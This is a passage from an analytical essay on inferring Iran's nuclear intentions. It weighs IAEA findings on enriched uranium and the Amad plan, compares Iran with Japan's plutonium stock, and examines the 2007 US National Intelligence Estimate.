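The IAEA's figures support the ministers. In May 2025 Iran held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent as gas, the form that centrifuges use, and only 2.0 kilograms in any other form. Of that, 1.6 kilograms were in targets that Iran had irradiated in its Tehran research reactor, and the rest was scrap. Uranium at 20 percent had a more obvious civilian use, because Iran was making it into fuel for the same reactor. Yet between February and May the stock of 20 percent uranium gas fell by 332.3 kilograms, mostly because Iran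 was using it to make 60 percent uranium.

Iran had already answered on June 3 in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It argued that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 percent and that IAEA rules set no maximum level. The only restriction, it wrote, is on diverting material to non-peaceful purposes, and the IAEA was monitoring all of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran concluded that Grossi had no right to call a lawful activity a concern.

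Iran had a strong case under the NPT. The IAEA itself accepted that enrichment under safeguards is "not prohibited per se", although Iran had agreed to a far lower enrichment cap in the 2015 deal. But a lawful activity can still be evidence of what a government wants. Iran was also right that inspectors were checking its 60 percent output, but they could not check its centrifuge production or visit undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol. Iran's case was weakest on what the uranium was for. In its reply, Iran claimed that the enrichment level met "technical needs for peaceful nuclear activities on a developmental scale", but named no reactor or experiment that needed hundreds of kilograms.

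Iran's stock of enriched uranium does not prove that it wanted a bomb. *How Iran Overplayed its Hand* (Smetana 2025) presents the stock mainly as a bargaining chip. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran first kept to the deal's limits and hoped that Europe would soften the sanctions. When that failed, it exceeded the limits in small steps, then larger ones. By 2025 it also faced an October deadline, before which the European governments could bring back UN sanctions. A growing stock put pressure on Washington to settle quickly. In the talks that spring, Smetana writes, Iran was willing to send its highly enriched uranium abroad and uninstall excess centrifuges if it could keep low-level enrichment and get relief from sanctions. Washington then demanded no enrichment at all, so nobody found out whether Iran would have carried out the bargain.

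The timing of Iran's decisions gives this reading some support. As Brewer recounts in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran slowed its accumulation of 60 percent uranium under an informal understanding with Washington in 2023. In early 2024, after US strikes on its allies in the region, it diluted a little of the stock. The increase at Fordow in December 2024 came the month after the IAEA Board passed a resolution against Iran. On June 12, 2025, the day the Board found Iran in noncompliance, Iran told the agency it would open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. A government rushing to build a bomb would have little reason to dilute its uranium or tell inspectors about a new plant.

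Iran's behavior in November 2023 fits less well. It sped up production again just after a Board meeting that ended without a censure, which Brewer takes as a sign of Iranian confidence. The dilution in 2024 was also too small to affect breakout time, so Iran gave up very little.

Even if the uranium stock was a bargaining chip, it was valuable only because Iran could have used it in a bomb, so it gave Iran both leverage and a weapons option. Smetana accepts this and treats hedging as a secondary aim. Iran's leaders may never have had to choose between bargaining and hedging.

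CIA director John Ratcliffe thought the distinction hardly mattered. He told senators that doubting Iran's intent was like watching a football team march 99 yards to the one-yard line and concluding that it did not intend to score. But Iran, unlike a football team, could hope to gain something by stopping short. The comparison also fits Iran's progress on uranium better than its progress on a bomb, which the Joint Chiefs estimated was still months away. The Defense Intelligence Agency, in the same passage as its estimate of less than a week, wrote that Iran "almost certainly is not producing nuclear weapons" and that its leaders had probably not decided to restart the old program.

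The stock is strong evidence that Iran wanted more than reactor fuel, but much weaker evidence that it had decided to build a weapon. Israel, which believed Iran was already moving toward a weapon, also relied on intelligence about secret work on weapon components.

### Japan's plutonium

Japan has far more weapons-usable material than Iran, and the IAEA considers Japan's program peaceful. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026) states that Japan owned about 44.4 tons of separated plutonium, which has already been extracted from spent reactor fuel, at the end of 2025. About 9.9 tons were in Japan, and the other 34.5 tons were in Britain and France. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, so the stock in Japan alone would count as material for more than 1,200 bombs. As with Iran, this calculation covers only the material.

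The IAEA has stressed that Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to produce highly enriched uranium of this kind. Among the eight countries with published plutonium figures for 2024, Japan was likewise the only one without nuclear weapons that held more than a small amount.

One difference is that Japan can point to a use for its plutonium, which it has made into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium for ordinary power reactors. In 2025, about 1.3 tons of it came back from France as fuel for two reactors at the Takahama power station. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects four reactors that can use this fuel to operate in fiscal 2026 and expects Japan to extract no new plutonium that year.

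This explanation has gaps. Japan's policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 it has also been to reduce the stock. But its reactors burned none of the separated plutonium in 2025, and the stock was the same size as a year earlier. An analyst who applied the compatibility test strictly would ask why Japan needs so much.

Inspection makes a bigger difference. Japan accepts the Additional Protocol, and in June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in the country had remained in peaceful activities. To reach this "broader conclusion", the agency must find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. For Iran in 2024, it concluded only that the *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities. Iran's mission quoted that finding in its defense, but the finding does not cover anything Iran might have hidden.

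In a statement to the Board that the IAEA (2025) released on June 9, Grossi said Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. Iran had also stopped following a rule that requires early notice of new nuclear facilities, which Grossi said had significantly reduced the agency's ability to verify that the program was entirely peaceful.

Where a state keeps its nuclear material and how it has behaved also matter. More than three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is in Britain and France, where Japan could not use it for weapons without those governments noticing. Iran kept its 60 percent uranium at home. It had also run a secret weapons program, and its officials threatened to reconsider their policy on nuclear weapons if anyone attacked their nuclear sites.

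Politics probably accounts for some of the difference. Japan is an American ally, and an isolated country with the same plutonium would get less benefit of the doubt. Japan may also have hedged. Smetana cites historical studies that list it among states that used latent capability as diplomatic leverage. The IAEA's conclusion covers Japan's activities in 2025, not the plans of its future governments. If Japan shut inspectors out, the agency probably could not reach the same conclusion again, even if the plutonium stayed where it was.

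## Reconstructing past weapons work: the IAEA and the Amad plan

Iran gets less benefit of the doubt than Japan partly because of the Amad plan, the organized weapons effort that US intelligence and the IAEA believe it ran until 2003. Iran denies ever having such a program. IAEA inspectors spent more than a decade trying to establish what happened. By the time they could investigate, most of the work had ended and Iran had emptied key buildings, so they relied heavily on documents from other governments, which Iran calls forgeries.

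### The first documents

In 2005 the IAEA learned of documents that a member state had obtained. The agency did not name the state, which was widely reported to be the United States. The collection, which inspectors called the "alleged studies", held more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, according to the IAEA (2011). It described three lines of work: producing a uranium compound nicknamed green salt, testing high explosives, and redesigning the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload.

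In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a work plan for settling the open questions about Iran's nuclear past. By the following February the agency considered six of them closed or no longer outstanding. The main remaining question was the alleged studies. The IAEA showed Iran some of the documents that spring, and in May 2008 Iran replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organizations, but dismissed the allegations as based on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data. Its reply focused much more on defects in the documents' form and format than on the work they described. After August 2008 Iran stopped discussing the matter substantively.

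### What the Amad plan was

The IAEA pieced together a picture of the organization behind this work from these documents, other governments' intelligence and its own inquiries. The organization's forerunner was the Physics Research Centre, which opened in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran. Iran confirms the center existed but says its job was to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the defense ministry. By the late 1990s or early 2000s, the center's work had moved into the Amad plan, which Mohsen Fakhrizadeh ran through a bureau known as the Orchid Office. Most of the activity took place in 2002 and 2003.

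The plan's numbered projects included Project 5, which was to supply uranium for a secret enrichment program, and Project 111, which was to fit a new warhead to the missile. Each had a possible innocent explanation on its own, since a country can process uranium for reactors and redesign a missile for a conventional warhead. In May 2008 the IAEA could not show Iran any connection between the two projects. It later saw documents that linked them, which made a nuclear purpose much harder to deny.

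According to intelligence from member states, senior Iranian officials ordered a halt to the work in late 2003 because they were worried about events in Iraq and neighboring countries. Staff stayed on to write up their results. Iran then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of the work. Writing up the results could have been ordinary good practice at the end of a project, but it would also have made the work easier to resume.

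The IAEA received information that some activities had resumed, with Fakhrizadeh still in charge. A series of successor bodies, most recently SPND, carried them out. The first of these bodies presented its work as ordinary military research and used university laboratories and students, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether any weapons work had continued.

### The twelve areas of 2011

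The IAEA published its evidence in November 2011, in an annex to its regular report on Iran. The annex set out 12 areas of concern:

1. Program management structure
2. Procurement
3. Nuclear material acquisition
4. Nuclear components for an explosive device
5. Detonator development
6. Initiation of high explosives
7. Hydrodynamic experiments (explosive tests of how materials behave under extreme pressure)
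8. Modeling and calculations
9. Neutron initiator
10. Conducting a test
11. Integration into a missile
12. Fuzing, arming and firing system

The agency judged the information to be "overall, credible". It concluded that the work had been part of a structured program until the end of 2003, and that some of it might still be going on. It was less confident about the years after 2003, because it had less information about them. Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011), a news report, likewise called the evidence of work before 2003 substantial and the evidence of later work shaky. An opinion piece published by PBS (2011) objected that the IAEA itself kept using the word "alleged". Iran responded to the agency that December in *Communication from Iran to the IAEA* (2011).

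### Parchin and the road map

In February 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. It suspected that the building had once housed a chamber for explosive tests. Inspectors did not get in until September 2015. In the meantime, ten rounds of talks on how to resolve the open questions ended in deadlock. A new agreement in November 2013 led to 18 practical steps. By the end of 2014 Iran had taken all 15 that concerned its declared program, but by July 2015 it had completed only one of the three that concerned possible weapons work.

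On July 14, 2015, the day Iran and the world powers concluded the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a separate "road map" for resolving questions about Iran's past nuclear work. Iran would send written explanations by August 15, the IAEA would reply with questions, and experts would then meet in Tehran. These steps would be finished by October 15, and the director general would give the Board a final assessment by December 15.

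The two sides had therefore fixed an end date before Iran had explained anything. The road map also required Iran to provide explanations but did not make the outcome depend on whether they convinced the agency. In December the IAEA reported that the two sides had completed every activity on schedule, but many of Iran's answers remained incomplete or unconvincing.

### The findings of December 2015

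The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reached five main findings:

- Before the end of 2003, Iran carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort.
- Some activities took place after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort.
- The activities went no further than "feasibility and scientific studies" and gaining some of the necessary technical skills.
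- The agency had no credible indications of such activities after 2009.
- It also had no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with possible weapons work.

The IAEA found activities "relevant to" a bomb and an organization "suitable for" coordinating them, but it did not say that Iran's leaders had decided to build one. It also reported no credible indications of such activities after 2009, which is not the same as finding that none took place.

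Computer modeling is the clearest example of work after 2003. The IAEA assessed that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Some of this modeling had no use apart from nuclear explosives, so it comes close to a single-use activity. But the calculations were incomplete and fragmented, which fits a few researchers keeping up their skills at least as well as it fits a program to build a weapon.

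### Two areas up close: detonators and Parchin

The alleged studies contained documents about fast, precise detonators that Iran developed in 2002 and 2003. An implosion weapon needs such detonators. Iran did not deny having them, so the dispute was about their purpose.

Iran gave the IAEA two explanations for its detonator program. The first was that its defense ministry had decided in December 2000 to develop safer detonators after accidents with explosives. In May 2014 Iran supplied a list of five accidents, but the IAEA found that they did not fit the program's dates and had nothing to do with it. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, which had happened at the right time, although at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. The second explanation was that Iran's oil and gas industry needed the detonators for work in deep boreholes. The IAEA accepted that the industry uses them for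 this. But by Iran's account the industry identified the need in about 2007, so that need cannot explain work done years earlier.

The agency concluded that the detonators had "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device" but acknowledged that such detonators were increasingly used for civilian and conventional military purposes. In 2011 it had described the non-nuclear uses as few. The evidence established that Iran had a capability and that its explanations were weak, but it did not prove that Iran had wanted the detonators for a nuclear weapon.

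The dispute at Parchin was about what the building had contained. Member states gave the IAEA satellite images and other information indicating that Iran had installed a large cylinder at the site in 2000 and then put up the building around it. The cylinder matched an explosives chamber described in the publications of a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program. Iran confirmed that the expert had been in Iran between 1996 and 2001, but said he had been working on making tiny diamonds.

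After the IAEA asked for access, satellite images showed extensive work at the site. Iran covered the building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof. It demolished five other buildings or structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. When Amano and his head of safeguards visited in September 2015, they saw no chamber but did see signs of recent refurbishment.

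Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA tested this claim with dust samples and found none of the compounds that long-term storage of such chemicals should have left. It did find two particles of processed natural uranium, which it considered too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. Iran also disputed the satellite images and presented its own aerial photograph. The IAEA then bought new images from other sources, which supported the claim that a large cylindrical object was there in the summer of 2000.

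The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building, and that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. It did not conclude that Iran had carried out the suspected tests. A state that destroys evidence can thus avoid a definite finding, although it gives others another reason to distrust it. A military base may also hold secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons, which could explain why Iran kept inspectors out. That explains much less well why Iran rebuilt this particular building after they asked to see it.

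### The decision to close the file

On December 15, 2015, the Board adopted a resolution noting that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". Iran answered the assessment the following month with its own written summary, in *Communication dated 7 January 2016 received from the Permanent Mission* (2016).

Critics thought the Board had stopped too soon. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, complained that for most of the 12 areas the IAEA had merely repeated its evidence from 2011. The group's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* noted that Iran had often offered nothing new, denied allegations without explanation, or given accounts that other information contradicted. The IAEA's report therefore left many questions open about both Iran's capability and its intentions.

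The complaint is fair for five areas, where the IAEA reached no judgment about what Iran had done: procurement, the neutron initiator, preparations for a test, integration into a missile, and the firing system. It had received nothing new on three of these since 2011. It reached some kind of judgment on the other seven, although for detonators and high explosives it said little more than that the technology could be used in a bomb.

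In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2015), Amano conceded that the agency could not reconstruct every detail. But he argued that it had clarified enough to assess "the whole picture" and to determine whether Iran had done work relevant to a bomb and whether it was still doing so.

There was also a political reason to stop. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had warned that Iran would not carry out the nuclear deal unless the IAEA closed the file. Iran had for years refused to discuss the alleged studies, so insisting on a full account might well have produced neither an account nor a deal. The deal would limit enrichment and allow much wider inspections, from which other governments could learn more about Iran's current activities than from a confession about 2003.

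Later evidence supports both sides. The IAEA now believes that contaminated equipment or nuclear material from the old program was in a Tehran storage yard when the Board closed the file. A fuller inquiry might have found it. But inspectors gained access to that yard in 2019 under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then observing as part of the deal.

### The archive and the four sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of documents about the Amad plan. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it on television on April 30. The IAEA (2018) responded the next day by restating its 2015 findings. It added that it evaluates all relevant information but does not discuss it in public.

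That September, Netanyahu publicly identified the storage yard, at Turquzabad in Tehran. Over the following months, the IAEA watched by satellite as Iran scraped and landscaped the ground. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. They also asked about three other sites that Iran had never declared: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and a place known as Marivan. Iran refused access to Varamin and Marivan in January 2020, but agreed to allow it that August after Grossi went to Tehran.

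In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment. He circulated it on May 31, 2025, as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), usually known by its document number, GOV/2025/25. The table summarizes what the IAEA concluded about each site and how Iran answered.

| Site | The IAEA's conclusion | Uranium traces | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
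| Lavisan-Shian | Staff had about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal and used it to make neutron sources for explosive tests in 2003 | No new sampling, because Iran had razed and cleaned the site by 2004 | No undeclared work took place, and the city needed the land for a road |
| Marivan | Iran tested implosion systems in 2003 and planned tests that might have used nuclear material | Depleted uranium | A former mine where crews destroyed old munitions |
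| Varamin | A pilot plant processed uranium from 1999 to 2003 | Processed natural uranium | The site produced sodium sulfate, and saboteurs probably left the traces |
| Turquzabad | Iran kept nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both from the old program there from 2009 to 2018 | Natural and low-enriched uranium | A district of warehouses and scrap, which saboteurs probably contaminated |

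The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and possibly other places had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s (*IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, The Jakarta Post, 2025). It also concluded that some of the activities had used undeclared nuclear material. The agency wrote that it had no credible indications that such a program was still under way.

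This agrees with the 2015 assessment that Iran had coordinated its work and that the coordinated effort ended by 2003. The new evidence weakens that assessment in two other respects.

In 2015 the IAEA described Iran's past weapons work as "feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of skills. Ten years later it reported that four explosive tests at Marivan had used a full-scale implosion system. That is well short of a finished weapon, but it seems to go further than the word "studies" suggests.

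Between 1995 and 2000, the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran secretly made uranium metal. In August 2011, inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium from these experiments than the 270.7 kilograms the operator had recorded. In 2014, they reassessed the gap and concluded that measurement error could explain it, because uranium in waste is hard to measure. The IAEA relied on this conclusion in its 2015 assessment that any nuclear material available to the Amad plan would have been within the measurement uncertainties.

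Iran gave inspectors a chance to check in 2022, when it dissolved the laboratory's metal and waste at its plant in Isfahan. The laboratory had used uranium from a single foreign supplier, which contained a distinctive trace of the isotope uranium-236. The dissolved material had less of this trace than expected, so other uranium must have diluted it. The shortfall allowed inspectors to work out how much had come from the laboratory. If the trace had been at nine-tenths of its expected level, for example, a tenth of the uranium would have come from somewhere else.

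The laboratory's waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared, and the difference was far larger than measurement error could explain. The material had been under IAEA seal since 2003, so the error had to be in Iran's original declaration. Iran replied that its tanks already contained leftover uranium. That could explain any extra uranium, but not the shortfall in the laboratory's waste. The agency does not know whether Iran used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or still has it outside safeguards.

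Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, thought the IAEA should have gone further. They write that the agency has the entire archive, which covers roughly 15 other major Amad sites, but did not combine this material into one account. They also write that Iran began building the Fordow enrichment plant under the Amad plan, to make weapon-grade uranium, and continued in secret after 2003. If so, the 2003 halt did not cover enrichment, the part of the program that matters most for getting a bomb.

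### Are the documents genuine?

Iran's most basic objection is that the evidence is fake. *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, an Iranian commentary on the 2011 annex, argues that the United States had only an electronic file and no originals. In its 2025 reply, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna said the case about the four sites was based on "fabricated data" from Israel. It called Israel a sworn enemy that assassinates Iranian scientists and has nuclear weapons.

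Some Western critics also had doubts. The journalist Gareth Porter argues that the alleged studies were forgeries, probably Israeli. One of his main points is that the missile drawings show a nose shape that Iran was already replacing when the engineers were supposedly working on it. This counts against the documents but is not conclusive, because a separate team of engineers could have been working from an old design. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer and former IAEA inspector, found the evidence weak and doubted that a chamber like the one alleged at Parchin was suitable for the suspected tests.

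Israel and the United States had a motive to exaggerate, so the IAEA tried to test the documents against other evidence. It asked the state that had supplied the alleged studies what its sources were and what forensic checks it had done. It collected information, including travel, financial and procurement records, from more than ten member states. It studied satellite images and scientific papers, and interviewed people who had been involved, including a leading figure in the smuggling network that had sold Iran centrifuge technology. It then checked whether the sources agreed on technical content, people, organizations and dates.

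The strength of this kind of agreement as evidence depends on how independent the sources are. If several intelligence services had received their information from the same place, ten matching reports might be little better evidence than one. Outsiders cannot judge how independent the sources were, because the IAEA has not published most of the material.

In 2015 Iran confirmed a significant part of what the IAEA had been told about the organizations involved. Inspectors also visited two workshops that appeared in the missile documents and found that their features and equipment matched. These checks make a crude forgery unlikely, but a skilled forger would have built the story around real people and buildings. Similarities between Iranian scientific papers and the modeling documents don't rule out a skilled forgery either, because a forger could have copied from the papers.

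The inspectors also made at least one mistake. In 2011 they said that a large explosives experiment had taken place in "the region of" Marivan, a city in western Iran. In 2015 they concluded that it had instead taken place at a location called "Marivan", which turned out to be near Abadeh, hundreds of kilometers from the city. They found the site by comparing the outline of the mountains and other features in ground photographs with satellite images, and confirmed the match when they visited in 2020.

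The uranium particles are better evidence, because inspectors collected them themselves. Some of the particles from Turquzabad had the same isotopic signature as the Jabr Ibn Hayan uranium. A storage yard that had never held nuclear equipment should not contain such particles. Iran's remaining explanation is sabotage. In May 2025 it told the agency that a secret network with foreign links had probably contaminated Turquzabad and Varamin. Its evidence was official documents, Western media material and printouts of two emails.

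Sabotage is possible, but the saboteurs would have needed uranium with the laboratory's signature, and most of the laboratory's material had been under seal since 2003. Iran could not produce any security footage from Turquzabad. It said the cameras went up only after Netanyahu had named the place, but the IAEA said that earlier photographs, including some from Iranian media, showed them. Iran denied that any such Iranian photographs existed. It also complained that the agency had never told it about the matching signatures. The IAEA says it did, but acknowledges that this was only recently and that Iran might need more time to answer.

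The conclusion that the uranium went into weapons tests rests largely on documents, photographs and videos, because even good samples cannot show what it was for. But the samples make the documents more credible. Information from other governments led inspectors to places that Iran had described as a scrapyard and a chemical works, where they found processed uranium. It is very unlikely that this information was right about the places but wrong about everything that happened there. The case that Iran had a coordinated program before 2003 is therefore strong. The evidence for work after 2003 is much weaker, and the samples add little to it.

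### What the Board found in June 2025

In its noncompliance resolution of June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board (2025) cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, but the Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

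Iran considers the whole inquiry illegitimate because the Board closed the file on Iran's past nuclear work in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* rejects that argument. Iran has to account for its nuclear material, however old, and could do so without confessing to a weapons program. Iran accepted a similar distinction in August 2020, when it and the IAEA said in a joint statement citing the 2015 resolution that the new questions concerned only material and activities subject to safeguards.

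The missing uranium matters mainly as evidence of how Iran treated its old program. It did little to bring Iran closer to a bomb in 2025, because the known shortfall involved natural uranium and Iran by then had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Albright and colleagues think that weapons work continued after 2003 on a smaller scale and under better cover. They consider the word "structured" misleading, because Iran could be working on weapons without a structured program. The Arms Control Association, however, holds that the old violations do not indicate whether Iran intends to build nuclear weapons.

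The equipment from Varamin fits either view. When the plant closed, its operators sorted the contents into 13 shipping containers and classed five of them as "essential", which suggests somebody wanted to be able to use the equipment in them again. The containers then went to Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018. The IAEA has not reported that Iran put any of the equipment back into use, and Iran may have kept it only because disposing of it risked exposure. In 2018 workers dismantled some of the containers stored at the yard. Others were probably removed intact, and the IAEA does not know where they went.

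## Judging that a program has stopped: the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate

The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had ended in 2003. US intelligence agencies had reached much the same conclusion in November 2007, in a National Intelligence Estimate titled *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. It reversed their May 2005 judgment, made with high confidence, that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". At the time of the estimate, President George W. Bush was campaigning for sanctions on Iran, and some members of Congress feared that his administration was preparing for war.

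### The Iraq precedent

Five years earlier, in an estimate of October 2002, the agencies had judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion of 2003, American experts searched the country and found no active weapons program. A presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

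According to Best (2007), in *Intelligence Estimates*, a report for Congress, the agencies produced the Iraq estimate in about four weeks. Their nuclear case depended heavily on aluminum tubes that most of them thought Iraq had bought for centrifuges. As far as Best could establish, nobody argued that Iraq might have only minimal capabilities. Squassoni (2007), in *Understanding the NIE*, writes that the underlying error was to assume what Iraq intended and then interpret its capabilities to match. The public summary compounded the problem by omitting many of the caveats in the classified text.

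The National Intelligence Council, the body of senior analysts that oversees these estimates, then changed its methods. It required the agencies that collect intelligence to submit formal assessments of their own sources' credibility. Each estimate would include a box explaining words such as "probably" and "high confidence". The council also decided never again to write a separate version for the public, which later left officials very little room to explain the Iran estimate.

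### A draft overtaken by new intelligence

Treverton traces the Iran estimate to late 2006. Iran was expanding its enrichment program, and some of the information behind the 2005 assessment was several years old. In that year's defense legislation, Congress also required a comprehensive estimate on Iran. The council made the job more manageable by dividing it into three estimates.

Agency representatives went through the nuclear draft line by line in several rounds, each lasting several days. In early June 2007 the next-to-last version reached Thomas Fingar, the council's chair. Its judgments were essentially the same as those of 2005, including that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Only the heads of the agencies still had to approve it.

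Then significant new intelligence came in, and Fingar's team stopped to evaluate it. The government did not disclose what it was. Goodman and Bowen (2008), in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"*, list the sources the press speculated about, including defectors, notes of officials' conversations, and intercepted calls in which senior military figures complained that the program had been shut down. They reason that the agencies would not have reversed their judgment based on only one or two sources. Their reasoning is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

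Intercepted complaints would be easy to stage. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008) quotes an unnamed British official who suspected that Iranians who knew their phones were tapped had deliberately misled the Americans. The analysts who wrote the estimate worried about this too. They reassessed the old and new information in light of each other and added an annex of alternative hypotheses about what the new information might mean. The finished document had 140 pages and 1,500 source notes, and a separate staff reviewed it for analytic standards. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, spent several afternoons questioning two of the people responsible for the estimate, demanding that they prove their case.

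According to Iran Watch's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Hearing* (2008), Michael McConnell, the director of national intelligence, later told senators that the agencies had also assigned groups called red teams to attack the analysis. They had also carried out a counterintelligence assessment of whether someone was misleading them.

A skillful deception might have survived all of this. But Iran would have had an odd reason to plant this story, because it confirmed that Iran had run a secret weapons program until 2003, which Iran denied. Iran would have had to judge that relief from pressure was worth giving its adversaries better evidence that it had lied.

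### What the agencies judged, and how confidently

The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on November 27. These are its main judgments, from the text that Treverton reprints.

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until fall 2003, Iranian military bodies worked under government direction to develop nuclear weapons | High |
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
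| The halted activities were Iran's entire weapons program | Only moderate, according to the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council |
| Iran halted the program mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure | High |
| Iran had not restarted the program as of mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was, at a minimum, keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
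| Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons | "We do not know" |
| Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons if it decided to | High |

High confidence generally meant that the agencies had high-quality information, or that the issue allowed a solid judgment. They warned that such a judgment could still be wrong. Moderate confidence meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence meant questionable or fragmentary information. Because confidence is separate from likelihood, the agencies could judge with low confidence that Iran had "probably" imported some weapons-usable material, meaning that they thought it more likely than not but had poor evidence.

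The agencies were most confident about Iran's activities in 2003, less confident about those in 2007, and not confident at all about what Iran's leaders currently wanted. They also lacked the intelligence to judge whether Iran would maintain the halt indefinitely or had already set a date or condition for ending it. Goodman and Bowen therefore think "suspension" would have been a better word than "halt". Together, the judgments describe a state that was hedging. It had stopped the secret work, kept the option of resuming it, and made no decision that the agencies could detect.

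The Energy Department's reservation deserves more attention than it got. The department oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so its doubts were backed by technical expertise. In Gwertzman's interview *Kay*, David Kay, who had led the postwar search for Iraqi weapons, called the reservation a direct contradiction of the first sentence. The two can be reconciled, but barely. Analysts can be very sure that the work they observed stopped and less sure that they observed all of it, but "halted its nuclear weapons program" sounds like a claim about all the work.

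The agencies' record was another reason for caution. In May 2005 they had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. In 2007 they judged that Iran had halted its weapons program a year and a half before that assessment. The halt alone does not prove the 2005 judgment false, because Iran could have stopped the work and still wanted a bomb. But the agencies also concluded in 2007 that Iran was "less determined" than they had been judging. This time they stated that they had not assumed Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons.

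U.S. intelligence agencies hardly changed their view of Iran's capability. In 2005 they thought Iran could produce enough fissile material for a weapon by the end of the decade if its work went unusually well. In 2007 they gave late 2009 as the earliest possible date but thought it very unlikely that Iran could do so by then. They considered a date between 2010 and 2015 more probable. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to have that ability before 2013.

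### What the footnote left out

The estimate opened with the judgment that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program". In a footnote, the agencies defined this as weapon design, weaponization, and covert uranium conversion and enrichment, excluding Iran's declared conversion and enrichment. Iran had restarted its declared centrifuges in January 2006, so the judgment was correct only under the agencies' definition.

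The definition separated secret enrichment from declared enrichment, even though both can use the same machines. This could produce strange results at a plant like Natanz, which was once secret. If its centrifuges had been running in secret for a weapons effort, they would have counted as part of the program, but not once Iran declared them. Phillips, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, complains that the agencies dismissed the threat from Natanz because the plant was no longer secret.

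The agencies had reasons for leaving declared enrichment out of their definition. They judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably make bomb material in covert facilities, since inspectors were watching the declared ones. Including declared enrichment would also have meant calling it weapons work, when they did not know whether Iran intended to build weapons. They could have avoided both problems by leaving the word "program" out of the first sentence and naming the activities that had stopped.

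Even McConnell later described the finding inaccurately. In Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009), he insisted that the agencies had reported only a halt to the design of an implosion warhead, but they had also judged that Iran had probably stopped covert conversion and enrichment work. Kay thought the existence of covert enrichment work would have been front-page news by itself. When he asked insiders, they told him the phrase referred to Iran's attempts to obtain a more advanced Pakistani centrifuge design.

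### Whether the wrong finding came first

John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, objected to the order of the findings as well as the definition. *The Flaws in the Iran Report* (Bolton, 2007) argued that the opening guaranteed people would misread the rest. It also argued that the agencies' view of Iran's capabilities had barely changed, and that civilian enrichment had always posed the main risk of breakout. Bolton later asked why the halt was in the first sentence if it was not the most important finding.

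The estimate opened with the halt partly because a June 2007 directive required analysts to call attention to any changed judgment, and the halt was the main change. The agency heads were also writing for senior officials who already knew that enrichment was continuing, but to whom the halt was news. They followed it, in the same sentence, with the judgment that Iran was keeping its options open.

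Treverton nevertheless calls Bolton's criticism "overheated but not wrong". The agencies followed a sensible rule of highlighting what was new, but this made what mattered most less prominent. Treverton finds it hard to believe that nobody foresaw how Congress would react to the opening, even if the public never saw it.

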